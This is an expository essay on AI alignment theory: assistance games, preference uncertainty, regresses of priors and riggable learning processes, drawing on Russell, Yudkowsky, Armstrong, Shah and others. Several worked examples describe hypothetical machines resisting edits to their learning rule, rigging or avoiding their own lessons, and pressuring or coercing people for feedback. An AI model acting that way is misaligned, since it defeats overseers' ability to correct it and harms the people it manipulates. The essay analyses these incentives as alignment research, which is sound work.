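Yudkowsky belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long been sceptical of Russell's proposal. The best-known version of the objection is in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which uses the term "meta-utility function" for the machine's probabilities over utility functions together with its assumptions about how those functions relate to human behaviour. Once the machine has gathered all the evidence it reasonably can, any remaining uncertainty averages out, as in the coin example, and leaves an ordinary utility function $T$. If people then try to change the learning rule so that it leads to something other than $T$, the machine has the same default reason to resist as one that started with a constant utility function, so the problem, according to Arbital, "reproduces itself on the meta-level".

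$T$ describes where the machine ends up, but $G$ makes the objection more general because it covers the whole path, including the questions the machine asks. A machine that has barely started learning already has a complete ranking of histories.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) puts the objection in less technical terms. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.) Assistance games were meant to avoid the need to write human preferences into a machine correctly the first time. Alexander argues that somebody now has to do the same with the rules for working out those preferences, because behaviour can be interpreted in more than one way. He had spent the day writing and rewriting the post, and a machine following a simple rule might infer that he likes to write and delete articles while frowning.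 On his worst days he has wished that the world did not exist, and a designer has to decide how a machine should interpret that.

Alexander also published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that a rule for learning preferences is real progress, just as a square-root algorithm is real progress over guessing the root. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule helps towards building a machine with the right goals, but maintained that the machine, once running, "still wouldn't let you edit the meta utility function".

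Austin Spizzirri of Belmont University makes a broader criticism in *The Specification Trap*, first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. Spizzirri calls the problem closure, the point at which a specification stops updating in response to whatever it governs. Assistance games reduce closure, because the machine's estimate of what people want keeps changing, but they do not end it. The machine can be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one, because every possibility in its prior is a utility function. As with water in the drinks example, no behaviour could lead the machine to conclude that people have no utility function.

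Spizzirri thinks that no single utility function can represent human values. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no single score can rank every outcome correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people act, at least roughly, in line with a utility function. If Berlin is right, the machine in an assistance game is estimating something that does not exist. Berlin's view is influential but not settled, and it is a problem for other designs too. Spizzirri accepts that a machine with several separate objectives must still choose one course of action, and can do so only by weighting the objectives, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person.

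Spizzirri also argues, without relying on Berlin, that using a machine can change what its designers' concepts mean. Suppose designers tell an assistant to get consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant builds a rapport with its users, who then approve things they would otherwise have refused. The original rule cannot represent the difference between approval that people give freely and approval that the relationship has produced.

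### A fixed function does not mean a fixed answer

In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a robot to maximise what is written in a sealed envelope. The robot's function is fixed, but the right action depends entirely on the letter inside. As the robot learns about the writer, its best guess may change from coffee to tea. A robot with the objective "fetch the coffee" would fetch coffee no matter who the visitor is. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) quotes Bostrom's comment that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

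Petersen explains why some part of any learner has to stay fixed. Learning means correcting errors, and an error is a departure from some standard. If a machine corrected its final goal against a further standard, that standard would be its real final goal. A goal could change at random without such a standard, but that would not be learning. Petersen's solution is that a final goal can be vague enough to leave a lot to learn. Ebenezer Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seems to change his goal from hoarding wealth to spreading good cheer, but one could equally say that he always wanted to be happy and was wrong about how to achieve it.

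If Petersen is right, having a fixed function is no objection to preference uncertainty, since every learner has one. The objection has to be that the machine has the wrong function. A designer may intend the robot to maximise whatever the letter in the envelope specifies, but the robot has access to the letter only through its learning rule. It therefore maximises $G$, which scores each history by the robot's own estimate of what the letter says. If the prior allows only for "coffee" or "tea", and the letter says "water", the robot will not learn what it says even if the writer reads it aloud.

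Fixing the function in advance also has an advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with different envelopes. If the robot must maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function was. If it must maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the function itself and choose one that is easy to maximise. They call a learning process riggable if the machine's actions can push the expected result of its learning in one direction. The problem goes away if the robot must maximise the function someone would have written had nobody switched it on, because a function written by the robot is no evidence of that.

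One test of this used a small simulated grid. An agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. It can also walk over to a parent and ask which career is right. In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. But its learning process counts only answers it has received, and until it asks, it gives each career equal weight. The agent learns to go straight for the money without asking. It values this at 4.9, although by the doctor's reward it scores $-0.1$. A second agent, whose reward depends on what the mother would say whether or not anyone asks her, goes straight for the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

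An assistance game avoids rigging because $\theta$ has a definite value before play begins, so the robot can discover that value but not change it. Armstrong (2015) had already found in *Motivated Value Selection* that a machine with probabilities over utility functions can completely avoid manipulating its own learning, although nobody then knew how to build a general agent of this kind. The drawback is that designers must work out a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

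Their finding raises a difficulty for Spizzirri, who wants a machine's values, and even the concepts behind them, to stay open to revision through its dealings with people. Spizzirri thinks regular retraining does not go far enough, because the machine still pursues a fixed target between updates. But a machine whose target is always open might steer the revisions towards a target that is easy to meet, as the agent that never asked did. Giving the machine probabilities over several learning rules would not help, because the mixture is itself a learning rule with its own $G$.

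### What it takes for a machine to protect its learning rule

Step 1 may seem trivial, because almost any behaviour maximises something. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent has done, it could have had a utility function that ranks exactly that history highest. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions a creature that just twitches. The twitching maximises some utility function, but that is no reason to expect the creature to defend its twitching.

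$G$ is more informative than the twitching creature's utility function. We can derive it from the learning rule before the robot acts, rather than inferring it from the robot's behaviour afterwards, and we can use it to predict how the robot will treat a visitor it has never met. But we can tell little about whether a design is safe from the fact that a single function exists. Armstrong and colleagues note that the combined function alone doesn't show whether the learning process behind it is riggable. A machine that manipulates its own learning may maximise the same function as one that cannot.

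The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, which needs further assumptions. The machine has to choose actions by predicting their consequences and scoring them with $G$ or something close to it. *What is ambitious value learning?* openly assumes something like this "by fiat", namely that the utility function is an explicit part of the AI, which then maximises it. The machine's predictions must also cover changes to its own program and extend far enough ahead for those changes to matter. A robot that plans for only one visitor has nothing to gain by protecting the rule it will use for the next. Finally, histories in which people change the rule must score lower than histories in which they leave it alone.

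The drinks robot can meet all of these conditions. Suppose it plans for many visitors, and one in five says "water". The robot can learn how often this happens and still treat the word as noise. After enough complaints, its designers decide to add water to the prior. Under the robot's present rule, serving coffee to someone who has said "water" scores 0.50 and serving water scores $-0.10$. The robot therefore evaluates the edit as a loss of 0.60 on one visitor in five, or 0.12 per visitor. This gives it a reason to prevent the edit, even though each of those visitors would actually gain 1, an average gain of 0.20 per visitor.

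The robot would not have the same reason to resist every edit. An edit is a human action, so the robot can treat it as evidence, just as it can treat a hand moving towards the off switch. Suppose the designers want to lower the prior on coffee because they know that most visitors drink tea. If the observation model covers edits, the robot can infer from the attempt that tea is more likely than it thought, and allow the change. The present rule can represent a mistaken prior on coffee but not a wish for water, so the robot cannot treat an attempt to add water as evidence that anyone wants it.

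For the machine to resist, it must also expect to gain more than it would lose. Arbital lists several cases in which a difference between the machine's utility function and human values need not lead to conflict. The two may agree about the best achievable outcome and differ only about worse ones. The machine's task may be so limited that most of what people care about has no bearing on it. The machine may expect people to be satisfied enough with the results not to interfere. Or it may lose more by fighting than it would gain by getting its way, as the drinks robot would if it lost more than 0.12 per visitor by preventing the edit.

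Step 4 therefore holds for only some errors in the learning rule. An error like the missing water recreates both defects of a fixed objective, because the machine ignores something people want and has a reason to keep ignoring it. Alexander concluded that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell said in their exchange that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. The drinks robot's designers produced a smaller version of that prior by forgetting one drink. Yudkowsky thinks the danger extends beyond such priors. He expects any learning rule people now know how to state to settle far from human values, even after the machine has gathered all the evidence it judges worth having.

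## Whether uncertainty about the prior ends in a regress

The drinks robot's designers had left water out of its learning rule, so it could not learn that a visitor wanted water. A natural repair is to make the robot unsure of the rule as well. It would give a probability to each combination of several priors and observation models, then update those probabilities as it got evidence. But the initial probabilities are another prior, which the designers also have to supply.

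### A prior over priors is still a prior

Let $m$ stand for a complete learning rule, with its own prior $P(\theta \mid m)$ and its own observation model $P(a \mid \theta, m)$. Let $P(m)$ be the probability the machine gives to that rule. Summing over the rules gives

$$P(\theta) = \sum_m P(m)\,P(\theta \mid m), \qquad P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid \theta) = \sum_m P(m \mid \theta)\,P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid \theta, m).$$

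The term on the left is an ordinary prior over preferences. The term on the right is an ordinary observation model, except that it covers a whole sequence of actions at once, because each action now tells the machine something about how to interpret the others. Together they form a single learning rule. A machine that started with this rule would draw the same conclusions about $\theta$ as the original machine after any given history, so it would also have the same $G$.

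If the designers are unsure of $P(m)$, they can assign probabilities to several versions of it, and summing over those versions removes the added level in the same way. The objection that the machine maximises one fixed function therefore applies however many levels the designers add.

### Two models of one visitor

Extra levels do change what the machine can learn. Suppose the robot thinks a visitor is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and has two models of how this visitor talks. In the reliable model, the visitor names the right drink 90% of the time. In the contrary model, the visitor names the right drink only 10% of the time, perhaps because they mix up the two words. The robot gives the reliable model a probability of 0.8 and the contrary model 0.2. The first answer is then right with probability

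$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

For one answer, this robot behaves exactly like a robot with a single model in which visitors are right 74% of the time. The two robots come apart when the visitor repeats the answer:

| Times the visitor says "coffee" | Probability of coffee, one 74% model | Probability of coffee, two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
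| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The robot with two models never becomes more than 80% confident that the visitor wants coffee. Under its models, ten answers of "coffee" are equally likely from a reliable visitor who wants coffee and a contrary visitor who wants tea, so the probability of the reliable model stays at 0.8, where the designers set it.

To find out which model fits, the robot needs some other evidence of what the visitor wants. Suppose it sometimes sees the visitor choose from a tray with both drinks, and it assumes that people take the one they want. The probability of the reliable model starts at 80%. It rises to 97% if the visitor asks for coffee and takes it, but falls to 31% if the visitor asks for one drink and takes the other. A second mismatch lowers it to 5%. After that, the robot brings tea when this visitor says "coffee", whereas a robot with only the reliable model would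 keep bringing coffee.

The tray works as an anchor only because the robot assumes something about how people behave at trays. A visitor who has said "coffee" by mistake may feel obliged to take the coffee. The robot would count that as a match and become 97% confident in the wrong model. It could also be uncertain about how people behave at trays, but then it would need another anchor, since it cannot tell what people want from the mistakes they make by observing behaviour alone.

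### The same regress in moral philosophy

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what people should do if they are unsure what is right. Suppose someone is 60% confident that eating meat is harmless and 40% confident that it is seriously wrong. They could follow the theory they think most likely, known as My Favourite Theory, and eat the meat. Or they could maximise expected choiceworthiness by scoring each option on the strength of the reasons for it under each theory, then averaging the scores, weighted by their confidence in each theory. If a steak scores $+1$ on the permissive theory and $-10$ on the strict one, its average is $-3.4$, so under this rule they should choose something else. A person who is unsure which of these rules to follow seems to need another rule for choosing between them, and then a rule for choosing that one.

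In *Should You Look Before You Leap*, an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Andrew Sepielli explains why the regress rarely stops anyone from acting. People wouldn't bet their lives on almost anything they believe, but they need a rule for handling uncertainty only when they are consciously unsure, and that feeling usually stops after a level or two. Sepielli does not think this solves the moral problem. A doctor who doubts that a drug is safe for a child is just as reckless if a large coffee gives her the confidence to prescribe it. Higher-level rules only postpone the leap of faith. He still thinks a later leap is better, because by then the person has given some weight to every rule they find plausible. Designers who stop adding levels when they run out of doubts are in much the same position as the doctor.

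Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that the regress starts. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. In another, Martha has studied the arguments about meat and is almost sure, correctly, that she may eat a steak. Weatherson thinks Carla would be wrong to use the bottle, but Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak. He holds that uncertainty about what an action will do matters morally in a way that uncertainty about morality itself does not, so nobody needs a rule for handling moral uncertainty.

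As part of his case, Weatherson argues against the principle that it is wrong to do what might be wrong when a safe alternative exists. Someone who is sure of this principle and has the slightest doubt that eating meat is permissible can work out that it is definitely wrong. They could then never be merely unsure whether eating meat is wrong, which Weatherson considers absurd.

His position requires moral truths that bind people who may have no way of discovering them. That gives us a standard for judging a machine but no procedure for building one. A designer who tried to install the true morality directly would have to write a fixed objective and get it right.

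*Metanormative Regress* (Tarsney 2019) uses the regress to argue that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it. Suppose that every rule applies only to people who accept it. Anyone who gives some credence to a rival rule that forbids what they are about to do must then find a rule one level higher that permits it. Reasonable people have such doubts at every level, so nobody, even with unlimited powers of reasoning, could rationally do anything. Tarsney rejects that conclusion and therefore the supposition. He proposes that the one rule that applies whatever people believe about it is the enkratic principle, which requires people's choices to fit their beliefs about what they have reason to do. For the sake of argument, he treats it as a requirement to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

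He compares this with a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts "A" and "if A, then B", but will not accept "B" until Achilles writes down the rule of inference as a further premise. It then demands another premise to license that one, and so on without end. The usual moral is that reasoning needs rules to follow as well as premises to believe. Weatherson, whom Tarsney quotes, writes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". In an assistance game, Bayes' rule and the instruction to maximise expected reward are rules of this kind. A machine could test them as hypotheses, but it would need some procedure for testing them.

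The exempt rule must also settle every choice, or the regress returns. Tarsney points out that someone committed to maximising expected choiceworthiness may still not know how to convert one moral theory's scale into another's. Designers have the same problem when they average reward functions. Multiplying one function by a hundred doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it makes that function dominate the average.

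### When the levels converge

The regress may also converge without any rule being exempt from uncertainty. Suppose we are unsure between two rules that value an action at 10 and 2. At the next level, we are also unsure which of two rules to use to combine those values. One takes their average, 6, while a more cautious rule gives the lower value three times as much weight and arrives at 4. Applying these two combining rules again gives 5 and 4.5, then 4.75 and 4.625, and the values converge on $4\tfrac{2}{3}$.

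Philip Trammell proved a general result of this kind. As Tarsney reports it, the theorem assumes that the person takes only finitely many rules seriously at each level, that each rule gives every option a value on a numerical scale, and that each value lies strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below. Without further strong assumptions, it guarantees agreement only at transfinite levels, which come after all the finite ones.

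Tarsney doubts that this is a general solution. My Favourite Theory adopts one theory's value instead of compromising, and many moral theories rank options without numbers or leave some unranked. A rule that always takes the lowest value also violates the conditions. If it replaces the cautious rule in the example, the values are 6 and 2, then 4 and 2, then 3 and 2, so they converge on the lowest value, 2. Sepielli had suggested a weaker possibility, that the list of options that might be permissible would only shrink at higher levels. Tarsney replies that if a person gives some credence to every rule, the list never shrinks because it always includes every option.

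A machine could calculate a fixed point like $4\tfrac{2}{3}$, but its designers would have to choose the rules. Convergence also shows only that the levels are consistent with one another, so the action in the example might really be worth 10.

Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that AI designers face a regress similar to the one in moral philosophy, and that existing strategies stop it at points that are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement. The arbitrariness matters less if evidence can correct a bad choice of stopping point.

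### Wider support and more evidence

Designers could stop at some level and give some probability to as many possibilities as they can there. The list of possibilities and their starting probabilities then stay fixed, which does little harm if evidence can overcome a bad starting point. Suppose one robot gives tea a probability of 50% and another gives it 10%, and both correctly assume that answers are 90% reliable. After the visitor says "tea" once, the probabilities rise to 90% and 50%. After a second "tea", they rise to 99% and 90%, so the second robot stays one answer behind the first. A preference with a starting probability of one in a million overtakes its rival after seven answers in its favour.

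Enough evidence outweighs the prior in this example because the observation model is right. In the example with two models, no number of spoken answers could move the 80%, and a wider range of models would have made things worse. If the robot had given the contrary model the same probability as the reliable one, each answer would have been right with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and the robot would have learned nothing about drinks from the visitor's answers. Designers therefore can't avoid the problem by including every possible model of human behaviour and weighting them equally. They have to decide which ways of misreading people are far-fetched, which is the kind of judgement they had hoped to leave to the machine.

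### Sets of priors and incomplete preferences

Several priors become one only if the machine averages them, and it could keep them separate instead. Suppose a robot keeps every prior that puts the probability that the person wants coffee between 30% and 70%, and prefers one action to another only when all of these priors agree. Serving coffee and serving tea are each worth between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the prior, so the robot prefers neither. If answers are 90% reliable and asking subtracts 0.1, asking and then serving the named drink is worth 0.8 under every prior, so the robot asks. If the answer is "coffee", the probability that the person wants coffee rises to at least 79% under every prior, and the robot serves coffee.

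A machine like this does not have to maximise any single function of histories, so the first step of the fixed-objective argument, as it stands, does not apply to it. But the set of priors is still fixed. If every prior in the set assigns water zero probability, an edit that adds water counts as a loss under all of them.

The robot also needs a rule for choices on which its priors disagree. If asking subtracts 0.3 instead of 0.1, it is worth 0.6, which is better than guessing under some priors and worse under others. A robot that judges each option by its worst case would still ask, although Neth observed that such agents sometimes have reason to avoid free information. Designers could instead have the robot leave every unsettled choice to a person. That rule would also be fixed, but it would make doubt about the prior a reason to defer.

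People's preferences may also have gaps. Developers who train language models on human judgements usually make someone choose between two answers, with no way to say that the answers are incomparable. A person who finds them incomparable may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that assumes complete preferences will treat this person as imperfectly rational. The off-switch results suggest that the machine would then have less reason to defer to them, even though they made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that machines must be able to represent incomplete preferences. This partly answers the complaint that every possibility in an assistance game's prior is a utility function, though the machine would still assume a fixed, if broader, range of possible preferences.

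### Learning with no top level

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that no level should be exempt from correction. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* starts from the premise that people do not have a perfectly good loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) at any level, whether for a machine's behaviour, for how it learns from feedback, or for how it learns to learn. All feedback is imperfect too, so the machine should treat no evidence about what it should do as final. A visitor might say "coffee", then explain that they say it out of habit, and later add that what they say about their habits is unreliable. Each remark changes how the robot should interpret the one before.

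People can comment on only a limited number of levels. Demski argues that high uncertainty would remain at the levels above, making learning at the lower levels almost impossible, as it was for the robot that gave its two models equal weight. He proposes using what is learned at each level to inform the others. If the robot finds that hurried visitors misname drinks, for instance, it could also expect them to misdescribe their habits.

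Sharing does the job that the tray did in the earlier example, and something has to determine how the sharing works. If the machine covers all the levels with one consistent set of probabilities, the levels combine into a single learning rule, just as two levels do. Otherwise, it needs some other procedure for revising itself, and it has to rely on that procedure at least while running it.

The proposal could still remove much of the harm. The drinks robot had reason to resist an edit because it could not interpret it as evidence that anyone wanted water. A machine that could always take seriously the possibility that it was misreading people would not have that limitation. Demski describes what such a learner should be able to do, but not how to build one. Jérémy, who reviewed the wider research agenda on the Alignment Forum with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, calls it a conceptual target.

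### Specifications that stay open

*The Specification Trap* denies that a machine can settle conflicts among people's values by learning their meta-preferences, meaning how they would want such conflicts resolved. Spizzirri argues that meta-preferences are values too and conflict in the same way, so appealing to further levels of preference either stops at an arbitrary choice or never produces a specification. Giving the machine a procedure for moral reasoning has a similar drawback, because philosophers who favour such procedures, including Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas, disagree about what results the procedures would produce.

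Trammell's theorem shows that an infinite regress can sometimes lead to a definite answer. But it requires rules that put every option on a numerical scale, and Spizzirri, following Isaiah Berlin, denies that human values have a common measure. The theorem's use against Spizzirri therefore depends on whether Berlin was right.

Spizzirri instead proposes a specification that never closes. An AI system can close in four ways: its parameters stop changing, its objective becomes fixed, human oversight lapses or becomes a formality, or the concepts it uses to interpret values become fixed. Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. By this test, an assistance game keeps oversight open but leaves the objective closed. An open system would revise its objective and concepts by experiencing the real consequences of its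 actions and taking part in moral discussion with people.

Spizzirri requires such a system to resist manipulation and to change its values in response to moral considerations rather than for its own advantage. Petersen's argument about learning implies that the system needs a standard for judging these changes. If the standard is fixed, part of the specification is no longer open to revision. If the system can revise the standard, someone who manipulates the system may also be able to change the standard so that it permits the manipulation.

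Spizzirri accepts that an open system's values might drift away from human values in ways that are hard to detect. The argument for taking this risk is that people can observe values as they develop and intervene, as they do with children, whereas studying a closed specification cannot reveal whether it still matches what people care about. The comparison with children is weakest for advanced machines, where the stakes are highest, because adults usually understand more than the children they raise, while the people overseeing such a machine may understand less than it does. Spizzirri also concedes that the arrangements for monitoring an open system are a specification that could close, and leaves unresolved whether oversight can stay open. A permanent rule that people may intervene would be closed in this sense, but might still be worth having.

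## Whether a fixed rule for learning preferences is better than a fixed goal

Every way of ending the regress leaves something fixed, whether a prior, a set of priors or a procedure for revising them. Defenders of preference uncertainty accept this, but reply that a fixed learning rule is much easier to get right than a fixed goal, and that keeping something fixed protects people from a machine that would otherwise steer its own learning.

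### Writing an algorithm instead of guessing the answer

Scott Alexander complained that assistance games only move the problem up a level. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied by comparing them with a square-root algorithm. Someone who needs the square root of a trillion-digit number can guess it, or can write an algorithm and prove it correct. If the algorithm only moves the problem up a level, Russell said, then computer science has never made any progress.

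One of the oldest algorithms finds the square root of 2 by taking any positive guess $x$, replacing it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$, and repeating. A first guess of 100 becomes 50.01, then 25.02, and reaches 1.4142 after nine steps. The rule fits on one line although the root has endless digits, and a bad first guess only adds a few steps. Similarly, a bad prior over preferences only delays learning, provided that it gives the true preferences some probability and the observation model is right.

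A small error in the rule does far more damage than a bad starting guess. Suppose a programmer computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a guess $x$ with $(x + 2/x)/2$, but divides by 3 instead of 2. The method then settles on 1 from every starting point, however long it runs. The programmer would soon notice, because 1 squared is not 2. The machine in an assistance game cannot check its answer this way, because it never sees the human's preferences, $\theta$. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the machine therefore cannot learn its observation model from data within the game.

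Yudkowsky conceded to Russell that a rule for correctly learning everything people want could almost certainly be written as a much shorter program than the full content of what they want. That doesn't mean anybody knows such a rule, or that it is as short as a twenty-line loss function. Yudkowsky predicted that any rule somebody stated in English would either be too vague to mean anything or be one for which he could "show how it kills you".

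Yudkowsky did not prove this prediction in the exchange, but Russell did not offer a finished rule that would refute it. Even a short rule can be very hard to find. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but people had watched the planets for thousands of years before anyone wrote it down.

Russell also argued that the rule need not be perfect. Suppose the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one so close to it that a machine maximising it would give them 99.9% of the utility they could have had. They would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. This argument holds if the loss stays at 0.1%, but a small error in the rule can cause a large loss.

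### How long a patient learner would study

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with critics that assistance games end in a fixed reward function, but he sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks people fear fixed reward functions because so much information has to go into one that they expect to get it wrong. A machine in an assistance game would spend a long time gathering that information before relying on the reward function.

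His calculation shows how long. Suppose that a machine has a billion years in which to act, and that every year is worth the same. A thousand years of study uses up one millionth of the time. If the study has a probability $p$ of doubling the value of everything the machine does afterwards, it is worthwhile when

$$(1 - 10^{-6})(1 + p) > 1,$$

which holds once $p$ is just over one in a million. So the machine should study for a thousand years to learn a single useful fact, even if that fact would very probably make no difference. Shah adds that finding out how to avoid a catastrophe would be worth much more than a doubling.

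The result depends on how much the machine discounts the future. The assistance game includes a discount factor, which designers could set so that each year counts for 1% less than the year before. A thousand-year delay would then destroy more than 99.99% of the value. If studying offered a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value, the machine would spend less than an hour on it.

It also depends on the learning rule, because $p$ is the machine's own estimate. A drinks robot whose prior leaves out water assigns zero probability to discovering that a visitor wants water, so it places no value on even a thousand years of conversation to find out. Shah's defence explicitly sets misspecification aside. A patient machine can gather evidence it lacks, but if its learning rule is wrong, the extra evidence only makes it more confident in its mistake.

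Shah concedes that assistance games may have very narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong observation model could produce a slightly wrong reward function, and if human values are fragile, that could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He would therefore want some researchers to look for approaches with wider margins, even if assistance games otherwise worked. But he is not sure the margins are that narrow, because people provide a great deal of evidence that they do not want to be murdered, and only an odd observation model would fail to account for it.

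There is less evidence for questions that ordinary behaviour hardly bears on. A machine that models people as noisily rational infers how they rank distant futures from how their actions change the likelihood of those futures. But people rarely choose everyday actions for their effect on the far future, so small changes in the model could greatly change the machine's conclusions. Shah answers that a realistic machine would also learn from what people say, and they can say that some future would be terrible. Since people sometimes say false things, the observation model must then also specify how far to trust what they say.

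Russell and Shah show that designers have to write down much less for a learning rule than for a complete goal. They have not shown that anyone can write a rule whose errors stay small when a powerful machine acts on it for a long time.

### How a machine can steer its own lesson

Fixing the rule in advance can also stop a machine from rigging what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how the incentive to do this arises, using an example adapted from an Eddie Izzard sketch. A machine is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each goal a probability of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is the right goal, and each death is worth 1 if killing is. The machine can also ask a programmer first, and the answer determines which goal is right.

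If the machine has no idea what the programmer will say, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. Causing three deaths without asking is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so the machine asks. Now suppose it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1. But if the machine's probabilities stay at one half until it hears the answer, not asking is still worth 1.5, so it causes three deaths without asking. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, the machine would instead have tried very hard to get the programmer's answer.

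The machine knows where its probabilities would go if it asked, but it has not moved them there. Armstrong proposes a condition that rules this out, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every possible goal $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{later}}(u) \mid a\big] = P_{\text{now}}(u).$$

A machine may expect to learn which goal is right, but whatever action it takes, the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later must equal its present ones. Bayesian beliefs about ordinary facts meet this condition automatically. If a machine met it and foresaw that the answer would be cake, it would immediately value only cake. Asking and not asking would then both be worth 1, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

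The condition is not quite enough. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the harder one to make. A reliable source is about to reveal that the right goal is the harder one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be the right goal, so the condition holds. But the news lowers the machine's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the machine has a reason to avoid hearing it. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the machine might learn. He thought this stronger version might be too strong to be useful.

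Armstrong and colleagues later turned these ideas into two general properties of a learning process. A process is unriggable if no action shifts the machine's expected reward function. It is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ has the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment, including the people in it. The environment determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the machine uses the history only to infer which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

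A variant of their banker-or-doctor example shows how rigging can lead to a worse result. Banking is again worth 10 and medicine 1, in each case only if it is the right career. The machine adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and it already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The machine asks her anyway, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking her lowers the score whichever career is right, from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best plan under an unriggable process never involves a sacrifice like this.

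Treating the right career as a fact to be discovered removes the incentive. Suppose the right career was settled before the machine started, each career has a prior probability of one half, and the parents' answers are only evidence. The machine already knows both answers, so hearing one again doesn't change its probabilities. Asking the father is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$, and asking the mother is worth 4.5, so the machine no longer has any reason to accept the penalty. An assistance game blocks rigging in the same way.

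Unriggability alone would not give this protection. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine will play white or black at chess, and the machine earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded instead if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half in either case, so the process is unriggable. The machine makes the switch because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

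### What a fixed prior does not prevent

In a 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong argued that assistance games might still lead to manipulation. The main reply in the comments used the example of a robot that could pressure a visitor into saying "tea". If the robot understands that the pressure produced the word, it learns nothing from the word about what the visitor wants. If it doesn't understand this, it doesn't expect pressure to change the answer, so it has no reason to apply any. The incentive appears only if designers tell the robot directly what to conclude from certain words, or make the preferences themselves depend on what the robot does.

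The first of these is easy to do by accident. A designer might start a machine at even odds between two goals and have it believe whatever the programmer says. The machine can rig this process completely by influencing the programmer, even though the process looks like a prior with a rule for updating it. The LessWrong post *why we want unbiased learning processes* explains that the machine's own actions help to determine what a human says, so the human's answer is not a fact that already exists for the machine to discover.

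Armstrong responded to the dilemma by arguing that a bad observation model can lead to much the same behavior without any rigging. Suppose a robot assumes that people are perfectly rational, points a gun at someone, and orders them to report that they are very happy. A robot with a sensible model would conclude that the person is lying, but this one concludes that they like being threatened. It harms the person even though it has not changed $\theta$. Shah holds that the best plan in an assistance game will not rig the learning relative to the game's own prior, but he agrees that a bad prior or observation model can cause harm in other ways.

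In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a post that began as a response to Shah, Armstrong argues that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so a machine needs bridging assumptions to infer what someone prefers from what they do, such as ordering hot pot in a restaurant. On this view, discovering a preference always depends partly on assumptions that somebody chose.

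An uninfluenceable learning process can still have a bad target. If a machine is certain from the start that it should maximise smiling, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing it does will change that objective. But the machine has a reason to drug people until they smile.

Everitt and colleagues studied the incentives of a machine that tries to learn people's real preferences directly, as in an assistance game. They drew causal diagrams and looked for paths from the machine's actions, through human feedback, to its reward. They found that the machine's only reason to interfere with the feedback is to make it more informative. This result assumes that the feedback affects nothing except the machine, that people's preferences don't otherwise affect how the world changes, and that the reward does not depend on the feedback itself. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because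 people constantly change the world by acting on their preferences.

A machine could also make feedback more informative by forcefully interrogating a person about what they want, an example given by Everitt and colleagues. Shah's calculation makes this more worrying. A machine that would give up a thousand years for a slim chance of a useful fact might also make someone suffer a great deal to get it, unless the reward functions it considers likely give that suffering enough weight.

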